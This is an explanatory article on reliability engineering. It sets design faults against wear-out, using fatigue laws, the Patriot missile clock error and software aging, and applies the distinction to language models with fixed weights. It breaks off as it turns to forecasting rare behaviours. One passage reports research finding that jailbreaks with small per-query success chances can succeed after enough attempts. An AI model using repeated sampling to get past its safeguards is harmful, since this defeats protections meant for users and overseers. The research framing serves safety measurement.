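# Latent design faults and wear-out in neural network failure

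## Design faults, wear-out and what a damage variable is

Reliability engineering studies how, when and why technical systems fail. Engineers in the field separate two broad causes of failure. A design fault is a flaw that a system has from the start and that goes unnoticed until some input or circumstance exposes it. Wear-out is degradation through use or age, which makes an item more likely to fail the longer it has been in service. A new copy of the same product will have the same design fault, so somebody has to correct the design. Replacement is often enough to fix wear-out, and the practical problem is to inspect the old item and retire it in time.

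On the standard view, ordinary software has only design faults. Neural networks are also software, but operators run them on chips that age, edit single facts inside them, train them further after release, and use them for increasingly long conversations and tasks. In several of these situations, performance falls with continued use. Whether any of this decline counts as wear depends on how wear is defined.

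### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists have agreed terms for the steps from a cause to a breakdown. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

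If a billing program computes daily interest as if every year had 365 days, the wrong constant in its code is a fault. In most years the fault does no harm and is dormant. In a leap year the program stores a wrong amount in memory, which is an error. When a customer receives a bill for that amount, the program has failed. But the program may instead overwrite the wrong amount or never use it, and Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never reach the outside of a system.

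The chain also runs from one component to the next. When a memory chip returns a wrong value, the chip has failed, and this failure is an external fault for the program that reads the value. A program can therefore deliver wrong results because of wear in the hardware it runs on, even when its own code is correct.

### A flawed calculation and a cracking wing

The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999 is a clear example of failure from a design fault. *Software Never Fails*, an essay on the engineering blog Entropic Thoughts, recounts that one module gave its impulse figures in pound-seconds, while the rest of the spacecraft read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so every figure came out too small by that factor. The module had the same fault at launch as when the spacecraft reached Mars and burned up, and nothing in it had deteriorated on the way.

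An aircraft wing fails differently, through metal fatigue. Each flight loads and unloads the metal, and over thousands of flights a tiny crack can form and grow. After enough flights, a wing that was sound at delivery can break in a gust it would once have survived easily.

We can tell the cases apart by asking whether a new copy would also fail on the fatal input. A new orbiter with the same software would misread the same figures, but a new wing would survive the gust. This difference is most of what "wear" means, and it can be described without mentioning metal or friction.

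The essay reserves the word "failure" for a change from working to broken. Software makes no such change, hence the title. In the wider sense of Avižienis and colleagues, the orbiter's software did fail, because it delivered wrong service. The disagreement is about terminology, and the wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open what caused the wrong service. The essay also distinguishes physical failure from wear-out. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a memory chip on the chip's first day or in its tenth year, because it is a random shock unrelated to the chip's age.

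An accident attributed to a design fault can also involve wear. The de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner, suffered fatal crashes in the 1950s when fatigue cracks opened in its pressure cabin. Caulkins (2004), in *What Makes Software Special*, lists the Comet among design flaws because the metal failed around its square windows, but the flaw showed up as the aircraft wore out. The design determined where damage would accumulate, and repeated flights caused it.

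### Why engineers say that software does not wear out

Littlewood and Strigini write in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software differs from other engineering products mainly because it is "pure design". All its unreliability comes from design faults, which result from human mistakes in reasoning. Hardware also has design faults, but random physical breakdown of components long caused most of its failures.

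According to Caulkins, a program that performs a calculation correctly when new will generally perform the same calculation correctly the millionth time. A car that starts on the first try should start on the thousandth, but nobody expects it to start on the ten-thousandth without new parts. Unlike tyres, which lose their tread through use, old software becomes useless because the systems around it change. Caulkins compares it to milk, which goes bad on the shelf whether or not anyone drinks it.

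Every copy of a program carries the same faults, so a spare copy that receives the same input will usually fail along with the original. Duplicate hardware is a good defence against physical faults because separate components tend to fail independently. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that engineers need a second version with a separate design to protect against a design fault that a given input reliably triggers.

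Software failures are still unpredictable, even though programs are deterministic. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a program that fails once on a particular input and internal state will fail there every time until someone removes the fault. But users do not know where the faults are or which inputs will come next, so they experience failures as a random process. If the operational profile, the frequency of each kind of input in actual use, stays the same, the failure rate does not depend on the program's age. For example, if one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, the chance of failure on the next input is 1 in 10,000 after ten inputs and still 1 in 10,000 after ten million.

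They also tend to come without warning. An engine that starts at 10 and at 30 degrees Fahrenheit will almost certainly start at 20, and a failing engine often makes odd noises for weeks. Caulkins observes that software allows neither kind of prediction, because its output can jump between one input and a neighbouring one.

Caulkins writes that software "almost never" wears out, and the "almost" is justified. Avižienis and colleagues describe software aging, in which a running program accumulates errors in its state until it slows down or stops, though they attribute this to faults in the code.

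### The hazard rate and the bathtub curve

The usual measure of how likely an item is to fail at a given age is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment for an item that has survived so far. If 900 pumps out of 1,000 are still running after a year, and 9 of them fail during the following week, the hazard rate at that age is 9 in 900, or 1% per week. The 100 pumps that failed earlier are not counted. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, likens the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which holds for this instant and may be different in the next.

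For many mechanical and electronic products, the hazard rate plotted against age is shaped roughly like a bathtub. It starts high and drops over the first weeks or months as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays flat for a long period, in which most products spend most of their lives. Finally, it climbs as materials degrade, and only this last phase is wear-out. The curve is often more a teaching aid than a measurement. Texas Instruments' glossary *Reliability terminology* notes that companies rarely have enough early and late failure data to fit one to a real product.

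A formula named after the Swedish mathematician Waloddi Weibull covers all three parts of the curve, one at a time. The Weibull hazard rate at age t is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here λ (lambda) is the scale, the age by which about 63% of items have failed, and k is the shape, which determines whether the hazard falls, stays level or rises with age. An item at hour 1,000 has 10^(k−1) times the hazard of one at hour 100, because everything cancels except the ratio of their ages. For k = 3 the factor is 100, so the older item is a hundred times as likely to fail in the next hour. For k = 1 the factor is 1, and age makes no difference. For k = 0.6 the factor is about 0.4, so the older item is less likely to fail in the next hour.

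NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with k = 1.5 and λ = 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of driving a year, about 30% of such pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, the hazard rises slowly with use, and a pump at 4,000 hours has only twice the hazard of a pump at 1,000.

k is not a direct test for wear, and a value above 1 does not prove it. A hazard rate describes a group of items, and the group can change while its members do not. Suppose half the units in a batch have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 0.001. The average starts at about 0.05. After fifty hours nearly all the weak units have failed and the average is about 0.0017, a thirtyfold fall, though no unit has improved. Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives errors in a newly released program as another example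 of falling hazard. The hazard there probably falls because the program's makers keep correcting it.

The other complication is that a hazard can rise without wear. A program that gets easy inputs in the morning and hard ones in the afternoon will fail more often as the day goes on, and a k fitted to its failures could well exceed 1. The program itself has not changed, so restarting it at noon would not reduce the afternoon's failures. A fitted k above 1 is therefore a reason to look for wear, but confirming it requires examining the item itself.

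### Crack length and the Paris law

A hazard rate is an average over many wings, so it gives limited help to an airline that wants to know whether one particular wing is safe. The airline needs to measure a damage variable on that wing. A damage variable is a part of an item's state that grows with use, does not fall without repair, and indicates how close the item is to failure. *Reliability data analysis*, a guide from the software company JMP, points out that such data can support strong conclusions about reliability even when no item has failed, which is why statisticians value them.

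In metal fatigue, the damage variable is crack length. *The merging of fatigue and fracture mechanics concepts* (Newman, 1998) reviews forty years of work at NASA and elsewhere. It describes how observers kept finding cracks earlier in a part's life and at smaller sizes, until it became reasonable to describe all fatigue damage by crack size.

The law that governs the growth of cracks came out of the Comet disasters. In 1955 Boeing was developing its first passenger jet, the 707, and gave a young engineer named Paul Paris the task of making sure that it would not fail as the Comet had. In his own account, Paris, in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor*, admits that he knew nothing about fracture at the time and read about 120 papers in his first weeks, most of which made no sense to him. The exceptions were those of George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Irwin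 had shown that the stress around the tip of any crack follows the same pattern and differs only in strength. A single number, the stress intensity factor K, gives that strength. For a crack in a wide, evenly stressed sheet,

K = σ√(πa)

where σ (sigma) is the stress in the sheet and a is half the crack's length. Paris's idea was that the swing in K during one cycle of loading and unloading, written ΔK, should determine how far the crack advances in that cycle. By 1959 he and his colleagues had growth data on two aluminium alloys from three independent sources, and the data agreed with the idea. Three leading journals rejected the paper. According to University of Washington's *Paris's Law celebrates 60 years* (2021), it finally appeared in January 1961, and in 1963 Paris and Fazil Erdogan published a fuller analysis. In its usual modern form the Paris law is

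da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth of the crack per load cycle. C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material.

Because K depends on crack length, a crack grows faster as it gets longer. If m = 4, for example, doubling the crack length raises ΔK by a factor of √2 and the growth rate by a factor of 4. For a crack that starts at 1 millimetre and breaks the part at 10, about 56% of the remaining life passes while the crack grows from 1 to 2 millimetres, and only 11% while it grows from 5 to 10. A part can therefore spend most of its life looking nearly undamaged. Growth is also very sensitive to load, since with m = 4 doubling the stress swing makes the crack grow sixteen times as fast.

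### The Palmgren-Miner sum

Often nobody can see the crack, and engineers have to estimate damage from the record of past loads. The simplest method is the Palmgren-Miner rule, often just called Miner's rule. Arvid Palmgren proposed it first, and Langer and Miner later arrived at it independently, as Manson and Halford, in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, recount. For each level of load, divide the number of cycles that the part has undergone, n, by the number that would break a new part at that load, N. Then add up the fractions:

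D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

Suppose a part runs for 10,000 cycles at a load under which it would last 100,000, and then for 40,000 cycles at a heavier load under which it would last 50,000. The first run uses up 0.1 of its life and the second 0.8, so D is 0.9. Under the rule, the operator can use the remaining tenth at either load, which gives 10,000 more cycles at the lighter one or 5,000 at the heavier.

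Nor, by the rule, does it matter which load came first. Real metal does not behave this way. If high loads precede low ones, parts usually break at a sum below 1, and in the opposite order they usually last beyond it. Manson and Halford fitted a correction to a large set of two-load tests. In their formula, a part that has used a fraction n₁/N₁ of its life at the first load has this fraction left at the second:

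1 − (n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4)

The effect can be large. Suppose a part lasts 1,000 cycles under a heavy load and 100,000 under a light one. After half its life at the heavy load, it has half its life left at the light load by Miner's rule, but only about 10% by the corrected formula. When the light load comes first, the corrected formula gives almost 99% of its life left at the heavy load.

The likely reason is that fatigue has at least two stages, crack formation and crack growth, which take up different shares of a part's life at different loads. Newman cites 1956 tests on rotating aluminium beams in which crack growth took up most of the life at high stress, while at low stress most of the life passed before any crack appeared. A part halfway through its life at high stress therefore already has a crack that later loads can extend, but a part halfway through its life at low stress may have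 hardly any crack.

When Miner's rule is wrong, it often errs on the dangerous side by overestimating a part's life. Kalluri and Bonacuse (2000) tested four sequences of pulling and twisting loads, and the rule generally predicted too long a life in all four. Manson and Halford's damage curves did better, with predictions within a factor of two of the observed lives in a majority of the tests. Engineers still use Miner's sum because it is simple. But the sum records what has happened to a part, and two parts with the same sum can be in quite different condition.

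### Five criteria for a damage variable

Crack length works well as a damage variable and Miner's sum works less well, for reasons that suggest the following criteria for any other candidate. The criteria generalise from fatigue practice and do not come from a formal standard. They do not depend on a particular material, so they apply as readily to a running program or a neural network as to a wing.

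1. It is a measurement of the item's state, obtained without counting failures. A rising failure rate is what a damage variable should explain, so the rate cannot serve as its own explanation. Crack length passes, because an inspector can find it on a wing that has never failed.

2. It grows with use and falls only with repair. The temperature of an engine also rises in use, but it drops again when the engine rests, and nobody would call a warm engine worn.

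3. Equal values mean equal risk, whatever the history. Miner's sum fails here because of the order effect. Crack length does better, with some reservations. A growing crack leaves a trail of stretched metal behind it, which can press the crack's faces together and slow its growth, so two cracks of equal length may advance at different speeds if their past loads differed.

4. Someone can read it before the failure, early enough to act. After a US Air Force F-111 crashed in late 1969, engineers put aircraft of that type through a test at high load, which showed that none had a crack above a certain size. They then took the largest crack that could have survived the test and calculated how long it would need to become dangerous. That calculation gave each aircraft a period of safe flying. The Air Force adopted the method for all its aircraft, and the US aviation regulator soon required it of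 airliners.

5. Its growth law carries over to new conditions. Because Paris and his colleagues expressed growth through ΔK, measurements on a small laboratory specimen apply to cracks of other shapes under other loads. The law has limits even so. Newman reports that cracks shorter than about half a millimetre grow much faster than it predicts from measurements on long ones.

The third and fifth criteria are therefore matters of degree even for the textbook example, and a small departure from either should not disqualify a candidate. But they do exclude the most common substitute for a damage variable, a plain count of use. A car's odometer reading rises with use, does not fall on its own, and can be read in advance. Yet two cars that have each covered 100,000 kilometres, one on motorways and the other on rough track, show the same reading and carry different risks. The odometer records exposure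 rather than wear, which a mechanic looks for in the bearings and tyres.

### Weights and context

Applying the criteria to a neural network requires knowing which of its parts have a state that could change. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Software sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap.

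When training ends, the developers store the weights in a file, which ordinary use reads but does not change. A model that has answered a million questions therefore has the same weights as when it answered the first, unless somebody deliberately edits or retrains it or the hardware corrupts a stored value. In this respect, the weights are more like the text of a program than the metal of an aircraft wing, which weakens with repeated use.

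A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, also depends on a context. It produces text piece by piece, and the context is the text available to it at each step, including its instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and whatever it has already written in the session. Each new piece of output joins the context and influences the next, so the context grows as the session proceeds. A new session starts without the old context unless someone carries it over.

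Entropic Thoughts counts language models among its examples of design error. The author asked a language model for ten famous software accidents and received a list that included the same accident twice. The author replaced the duplicate with the model itself, arguing that its unreliability is, and always has been, part of its architecture. This is a natural reading for the weights, which do not change between the first answer and the last. It is less obviously right for the context, which changes with every exchange and can retain the model's earlier mistakes.

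## The Patriot missile clock and software that degrades while running

Like a language model, an ordinary program has a fixed part, its code, and a part that changes while the program runs, the values it holds in memory. Some programs work less well the longer they run. The best-known case is the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traces the failure to the battery's weapons control computer.

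When the radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar system then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the missile's echo and never tracks the missile.

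The Patriot's designers expected it to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, with each battery running for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place, and the one at the air base had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

### One tenth of a second in 24 bits

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and this count was exact. To predict a position, the computer needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 0.1. But a binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, and the pattern repeats for ever. The Patriot's registers, the slots in which it did arithmetic, were only 24 bits long. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*,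 the first 23 digits after the point give

0.1 × (1 − 2^−20)

which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick therefore counted for about 0.000000095 seconds too little. After t seconds of running, the converted time was short by t × 2^−20:

- after 8 hours, 28,800 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.0275 seconds
- after 100 hours, 360,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO reports the same errors and converts them into distances, which imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

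| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Recordings from Israeli batteries showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Army officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would take about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times that limit.

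### An incomplete correction

This arithmetic does not fully explain the failure. Skeel points out that tracking a missile should depend on the time between two radar pulses, not on how long the computer has been running. If both pulse times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres.

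Skeel found the explanation in a later change to the software. The original code was about twenty years old, and programmers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers inserted it in only some of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

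On this account, the truncated constant did almost no harm until somebody partly corrected it. The version that ran at Dhahran had the complete fault when it was installed, but the software of twenty years earlier probably did not.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, identifies two design faults. The program represented time in an unsuitable format, and it used the time since start-up for a calculation that did not need it. Ladkin argues that correcting either fault would have been enough. Skeel's account suggests that using the old conversion everywhere would have been a third remedy.

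### Two weeks of warning

The Army's Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their batteries, while US commanders had decided against them because they feared the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February.

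On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. GAO found that officials had not used the Israeli data to work out a limit, although the calculation is simple. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A restart would have removed the error in 60 to 90 seconds by resetting the clock to zero. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova write in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation* that restarting the computer every 8 hours could have prevented the deaths. Restarting that often would have kept the Scud inside the range gate, but an interception was less certain, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

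### Software aging and rejuvenation

The Patriot is an example of software aging, the decline of a program as it runs. A more common cause of aging is a memory leak. A program takes memory from the operating system for each job and should return it afterwards. If the code fails to return it in some cases, the program holds a little more memory each time, until none is left. Failing to close files can cause a similar problem, because an operating system limits how many can be open at once. Rounding errors can also build up in a value that a program keeps updating.

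Software engineers distinguish such faults by how reliably they can reproduce the failures. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, causes a failure every time under the same conditions. Testing is good at finding these faults, and engineers fix them by correcting the code. A Mandelbug, named after the fractal mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, causes failures that come and go under what look like identical conditions, so trying again often works. The failure may depend on the order in which the operating system runs several tasks, or it may occur long after its trigger.

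Aging-related bugs are Mandelbugs that cause failures more often the longer a program runs. In some, errors accumulate in the program or its environment, as with a leak. In others, the running time itself makes the fault more likely to take effect. The Patriot's fault was the second kind, because the clock's count stayed correct and only its conversion into seconds became less accurate.

A spare copy of a program is little help against a Bohrbug, but it can help against an aging-related bug if the two copies started at different times. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, and any battery restarted that morning would have had a nearly correct range gate.

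Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) named the standard countermeasure in *Software rejuvenation*. Rejuvenation means shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. Operators can restart a server when it is least busy, and a long scientific calculation can resume from a saved checkpoint. Huang and colleagues, who worked at AT&T, built a reusable module to do this and described its use in a system that collected telephone billing data.

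They also derived the conditions under which rejuvenation is worthwhile. A restart always takes time, and it prevents failures only if the hazard rate rises with running time. For the Patriot, restarting every 8 hours would have put a battery out of operation for at most four and a half minutes a day, or about 0.3% of the time.

### Measuring the decline

Researchers can measure aging without waiting for a crash by recording how much of each resource a system uses. Grottke, Li and colleagues, in *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, ran the Apache web server for 25 days at 400 requests per second, slightly above its capacity of about 390. Average response time rose by 0.061 milliseconds per hour, or about 37 milliseconds over the 25 days. Use of swap space, disk space that serves as overflow memory, grew by 7.7 kilobytes per hour.

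Swap use also dropped sharply early every Sunday, when a log-archiving routine stopped all of the server's worker processes and started new ones. This accidentally rejuvenated the server, and Grottke and colleagues expect that swap use would have grown considerably faster without it. A single resource can be a poor guide to the state of the whole system. Free physical memory, for example, rose during the test, although aging should have made it fall. The researchers suspect that free memory was already near its minimum at the start and that the operating system was moving inactive processes to disk.

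*A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging* (Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues, 1998) proposed a way to turn such a trend into a forecast. Its "estimated time to exhaustion" is the remaining amount of a resource divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. The researchers monitored workstations at Duke University for about 53 days. One machine began with 67,639 kilobytes of free memory and lost 972 a day, so its estimated time to exhaustion was about 70 days. Its table of open files would have taken about 14 years to fill.

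Trivedi and colleagues report that machines ran out of resources much earlier than forecast. One reason is that the rate of depletion depends on the machine's workload. On a workstation called Rossby, swap use grew by about 119 kilobytes every ten minutes in one busy state and hardly at all in most others. When they took workload into account, the estimated time until Rossby's swap space ran out fell from 2,276 days to 454. The simple method, which ignores workload, had given 1,024 days for the same machine in the earlier study, so its result also depended heavily on the period of measurement.

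Newer software also degrades while running. In *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) took programs written by language models and ran each for 48 hours. Memory use grew in most of them, and comparable programs written by people showed similar trends.

*Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) measured the server software that runs a language model and passes requests to it. All six of the 36-hour tests found a memory leak, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes per hour. Every test used the same model, so Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the leaks to the software around it. Users would have noticed almost nothing, and even the fastest leak would total about 110 megabytes in a month.

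### Is the running time an input?

The Patriot also came up in a dispute among safety engineers on a mailing list in March 2015. Holloway (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, maintains that software cannot wear out. If it handles a sequence of inputs properly one day, Holloway argues, it will not fail the next day on the same sequence in the same environment. Holloway adds that this may strictly apply only to deterministic software.

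In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message in the same discussion, Squair (2015) defends the opposite view. Squair had offered the Patriot as an example of a failure caused by time rather than by inputs. Another engineer, Nick Tudor, replied that time was the input, that every Patriot would have failed once it ran beyond its expected conditions of use, and that the developers should have verified the effects of time. Squair asks whether time is also an input to a wing that fails from fatigue. In Squair's view, the number of use cycles matters in both cases, and to an outside observer both the wing and the program wear out.

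Whether Holloway's claim holds for the Patriot depends on where the sequence of inputs begins. If it begins at start-up and includes every tick of the clock, a second battery that went through the same 100 hours would misplace its range gate by the same 687 metres, whatever the date. The accumulated time is then part of the input, and the flaw is purely one of design. But two identical new wings that went through the same loads in the same order would also break at about the same point, and engineers still say that wings wear out.

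Now suppose the sequence begins with the first radar echo from the Scud. A battery that has run for one hour will track the missile, but the same battery after 100 hours will lose it, although the echoes are identical. The accumulated running time is now part of the battery's condition, so the battery has worn.

The second boundary is more useful to someone operating the system. An operator at Dhahran did not choose the clock's value as one chooses an input, and could only leave the computer running or restart it. Avižienis and colleagues likewise treat errors as part of a system's own state. Holloway's claim is true of the program as stored text, but not of a running copy.

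Squair's argument also has weaknesses. Seeing a program's results get worse is weak evidence that the program has degraded, because harder inputs can have the same effect. A better test is to restart the program and give it the same inputs. By this test the Patriot had degraded, since a restart would have put the range gate back in place for the same Scud.

Software can degrade with running time even when it is not heavily used. The Patriot's clock ticked ten times a second whether or not there was anything to track. Cotroneo and Cukic ran one of their servers at two request rates, and it leaked 103 kilobytes of memory per hour at the low rate and 31 at the high rate. They infer that the leak depended mainly on elapsed time, although they tested each rate only once.

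Restarting a program restores its exact initial state with little effort, whereas a cracked wing needs new metal. But the restarted program degrades in the same way as before until somebody corrects the code. The Patriot's design determined where the damage would accumulate, as the Comet's square windows did, so the failure was both a design fault and wear.

### The clock error as a damage variable

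The clock error meets the five criteria for a damage variable unusually well. It is a measurable part of the system's state, and data from Israeli recorders showed its effect on the range gate without any count of missed missiles. The error grew for as long as the computer was on, and only a restart removed it, which satisfies the second criterion if a restart counts as repair, as replacing a worn part does. Engineers modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation required a shutdown of at least one to two hours, which would also have reset the clock.

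The clock meets the third criterion, that equal values mean equal risk, better than crack length does. Every tick added the same error, whatever the battery was doing, so two batteries with the same software and the same running time had the same error. This is also why a plain count of use works here, unlike a car's odometer, which counts rough and smooth miles alike.

The error was also detectable before the attack. The data that arrived on 11 February, two weeks earlier, were enough to set a 20-hour limit on continuous running. The Army did not set one, which was a failure of maintenance.

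The growth law carries over to new targets, because the shift of the range gate is simply

shift = target speed × running time × 2^−20

An aircraft at Mach 2 flies at about a third of the speed assumed in GAO's figures. With the same range gate, a battery tracking such aircraft could have run for about 60 hours before the shift reached 50%, which helps to explain why the fault had not mattered earlier. But this relation between running time and shift does not apply to other versions of the software. A version that used the same time conversion throughout would have had almost no shift at the same clock reading.

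Memory leaks meet the criteria less well. An operator can measure free memory before a crash, and a restart restores it. But free memory that lasts for weeks on a quiet machine can run out much sooner on a busy one, so a leak rate measured under one workload is a poor predictor of the rate under another.

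## Failures of a language model whose weights do not change

The Patriot's code stayed the same while it ran, but its clock count grew. A language model with fixed weights has no similar count when it answers short, unrelated questions, each in a new session.

If a language model whose weights do not change answers its millionth question wrongly, a fresh copy would have been just as likely to get that question wrong. These failures therefore come from design faults, by the same test that distinguished the orbiter from the wing.

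A flaw in the model's weights can be called a design fault because it is present from the start in every copy, though the word "design" fits a little loosely. Littlewood and Strigini trace design faults to human mistakes in reasoning, but training software, not a person, set the weights, and a flaw in them may come from missing or misleading examples. Developers therefore have no wrong line of code to correct.

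### Failure regions and the operational profile

The inputs on which a program fails make up its failure region. For the billing program that assumes a 365-day year, the region consists of all bills for leap years. How often users run into a failure region depends on the operational profile. The overall chance of failure per query is

p = Σ q(x) f(x)

where q(x) is the share of queries that are x, f(x) is the chance that the model fails on x, and the sum runs over all possible queries.

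Suppose a model always makes a mistake when it converts a date from the Julian calendar. A historian asks for such a conversion in one question out of 50, and an accountant in one out of 100,000. If each asks 50 questions a day, the historian gets a wrong date about once a day and the accountant about once every five and a half years, though both use the same weights. If the accountant takes up family history and asks for more of these conversions, the accountant's failure rate will rise without any change in the weights.

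A test score is valid only for the mix of questions in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that failure-free operation in one context is usually weak evidence of reliability in another, even a similar one.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model often answers the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. One reason is that at each step the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The f(x) of a language model can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

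Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this number the elicitation probability of a query. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that seems not to work may therefore succeed after enough attempts.

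A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often does not. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes asking an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

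The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it keeps three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the chips divide up their additions differently depending on the batch's size. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which is more probable, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

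He replaced the usual routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also affect answers. In reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, early rounding differences can grow until they change the model's accuracy.

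Whether such a system is deterministic depends on what one counts as part of it, as it did for the Patriot's clock. Thinking Machines point out that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers. A single user does not see the other requests, so the variation looks random. It could follow a daily pattern, since servers are busier at some hours than others. But load is more like an engine's temperature than the length of a crack, because it falls again at night without any repair.

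### A one-in-a-million failure

When each query has the same small chance p of triggering some behaviour, independently of the others, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a behaviour with a chance of one in a million per query, this gives:

| Queries | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
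| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, a developer who tests the model on 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it. After release, it may take days or weeks to appear, and then it keeps recurring. The chance per query stays constant, so the Weibull shape parameter k is 1, although from the outside the pattern looks much like the onset of wear. At a billion queries a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day from the first day.

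Real queries differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues use a more general form. They multiply together each query's chance of not triggering the behaviour, and subtract the product from 1:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An average failure rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. Every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or one query in a million might fail every time while the rest never do. If queries arrive at random, the table above is correct in both cases, so a user can distinguish them by repeating a failed query but not by counting failures. If the risk is spread evenly, the second attempt will almost certainly succeed, as with a Mandelbug. If it is concentrated in a few queries, the second attempt will also fail, as with a Bohrbug, and the developer can at least look for what those queries have in common.

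### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are an early example of a dormant fault in language models. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain odd strings. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, one model answered "distribute".

The cause probably dates from before training, when developers set the vocabulary of tokens by counting which strings were common in a collection of text. The username was apparently common enough there to get its own token, but it seems to have been rare or absent in the text used to train the weights, so training hardly adjusted the numbers that represent it. The flaw was in the model at release but had no effect until somebody typed the string.

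Engineers can find under-trained tokens before they cause a failure. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published a method that identifies likely candidates from a model's weights alone and then confirms them by prompting the model. They found under-trained tokens in many models. This flaw does not grow with use as a crack in an aircraft wing does, so the same inspection after a billion queries would give the same result.

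### Forecasting rare behaviours

Most flaws in the weights do not show up in such a simple inspection, and developers cannot test a model on billions of queries before release. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a small test could predict how a model behaves at a much larger scale.

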